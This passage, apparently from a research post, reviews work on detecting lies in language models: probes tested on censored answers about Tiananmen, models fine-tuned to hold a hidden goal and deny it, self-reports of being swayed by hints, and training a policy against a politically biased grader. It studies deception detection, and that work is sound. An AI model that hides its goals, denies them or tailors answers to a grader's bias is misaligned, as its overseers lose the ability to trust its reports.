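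In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on labelled examples, using only falsehoods that are easy to identify. Most of the 163,016 examples are conversations in which a model answers a question and then says whether its answer was accurate. They tested the probes on six Chinese models' answers to the 90 censored questions. For every model except the smallest, the probes scored a false answer higher than a truthful one at least 98% of the time.

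This is a strong result, but the test used only answers that a judge rated clearly false or clearly truthful. False answers on these subjects may also share an evasive style that a probe could detect. A further experiment addresses the problem of style with models fine-tuned to have a hidden goal and deny it, so that the same denial is a lie from one model and honest from another. The best probe distinguished lies from honest denials almost perfectly for some of these models, but was right only 63% of the time for one of the eight. Hollinsworth and colleagues give evidence that this model may not have believed it had the goal.

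Probes may add little to asking the model directly. Hollinsworth and colleagues found questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then gave it a hint that changed its answer. In most of the larger models, the probability that the model would admit being swayed was nearly as good a signal as the best probe. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that, for the best models, a single stated probability has over 90% of the predictive power of a belief inferred from many responses. Neither result shows that asking would work with a model trained to hide its beliefs from questioners.

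A probe also can't be more accurate than the model's beliefs. If the model has learned a false date, the probe shouldn't flag it as a lie when the model states it. And because researchers train probes on falsehoods that people can identify, a probe may learn to detect what people would recognize as false rather than what the model believes is false. Tests on Tiananmen can't rule this out, since people outside the reach of the censorship know what happened.

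### What research on recall can contribute

Much of the research on recall should apply to withheld facts with known answers. Repeated sampling can produce true answers. Reinforcement learning should work too, because it needs only occasional true answers to reward, and Qwen3-32B states some of the facts in many of its answers. Casademunt and colleagues tried only supervised training, so reinforcement learning remains untested here. The grader would have to be free of the same censorship, or it might mark true answers as wrong even when given the reference answer.

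Much less of this work applies when nobody knows the answer, because accessibility, pass@k and the rewards from graders and frozen answerers all depend on a reference answer. Sampling can still produce candidate answers, but it can't show which of them is right.

Recall training improves answers to questions outside the training set. This is the most relevant finding because any solution would have to carry over from questions people can check to ones they can't. But researchers could check every answer in those experiments, and a model would have improved in the same way whether it learned to report what it knows or to predict the reference answer.

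Censored models could provide a better test. Researchers could train an uncensored policy with a censored model as the grader, giving the grader no reference answers and training mainly on subjects where it is reliable. The training would need to include some hint of the grader's political bias, so that the policy could learn to predict its judgments. If the policy then began to repeat the official account when asked about Tiananmen, it would have learned to match its answers to the grader's bias.
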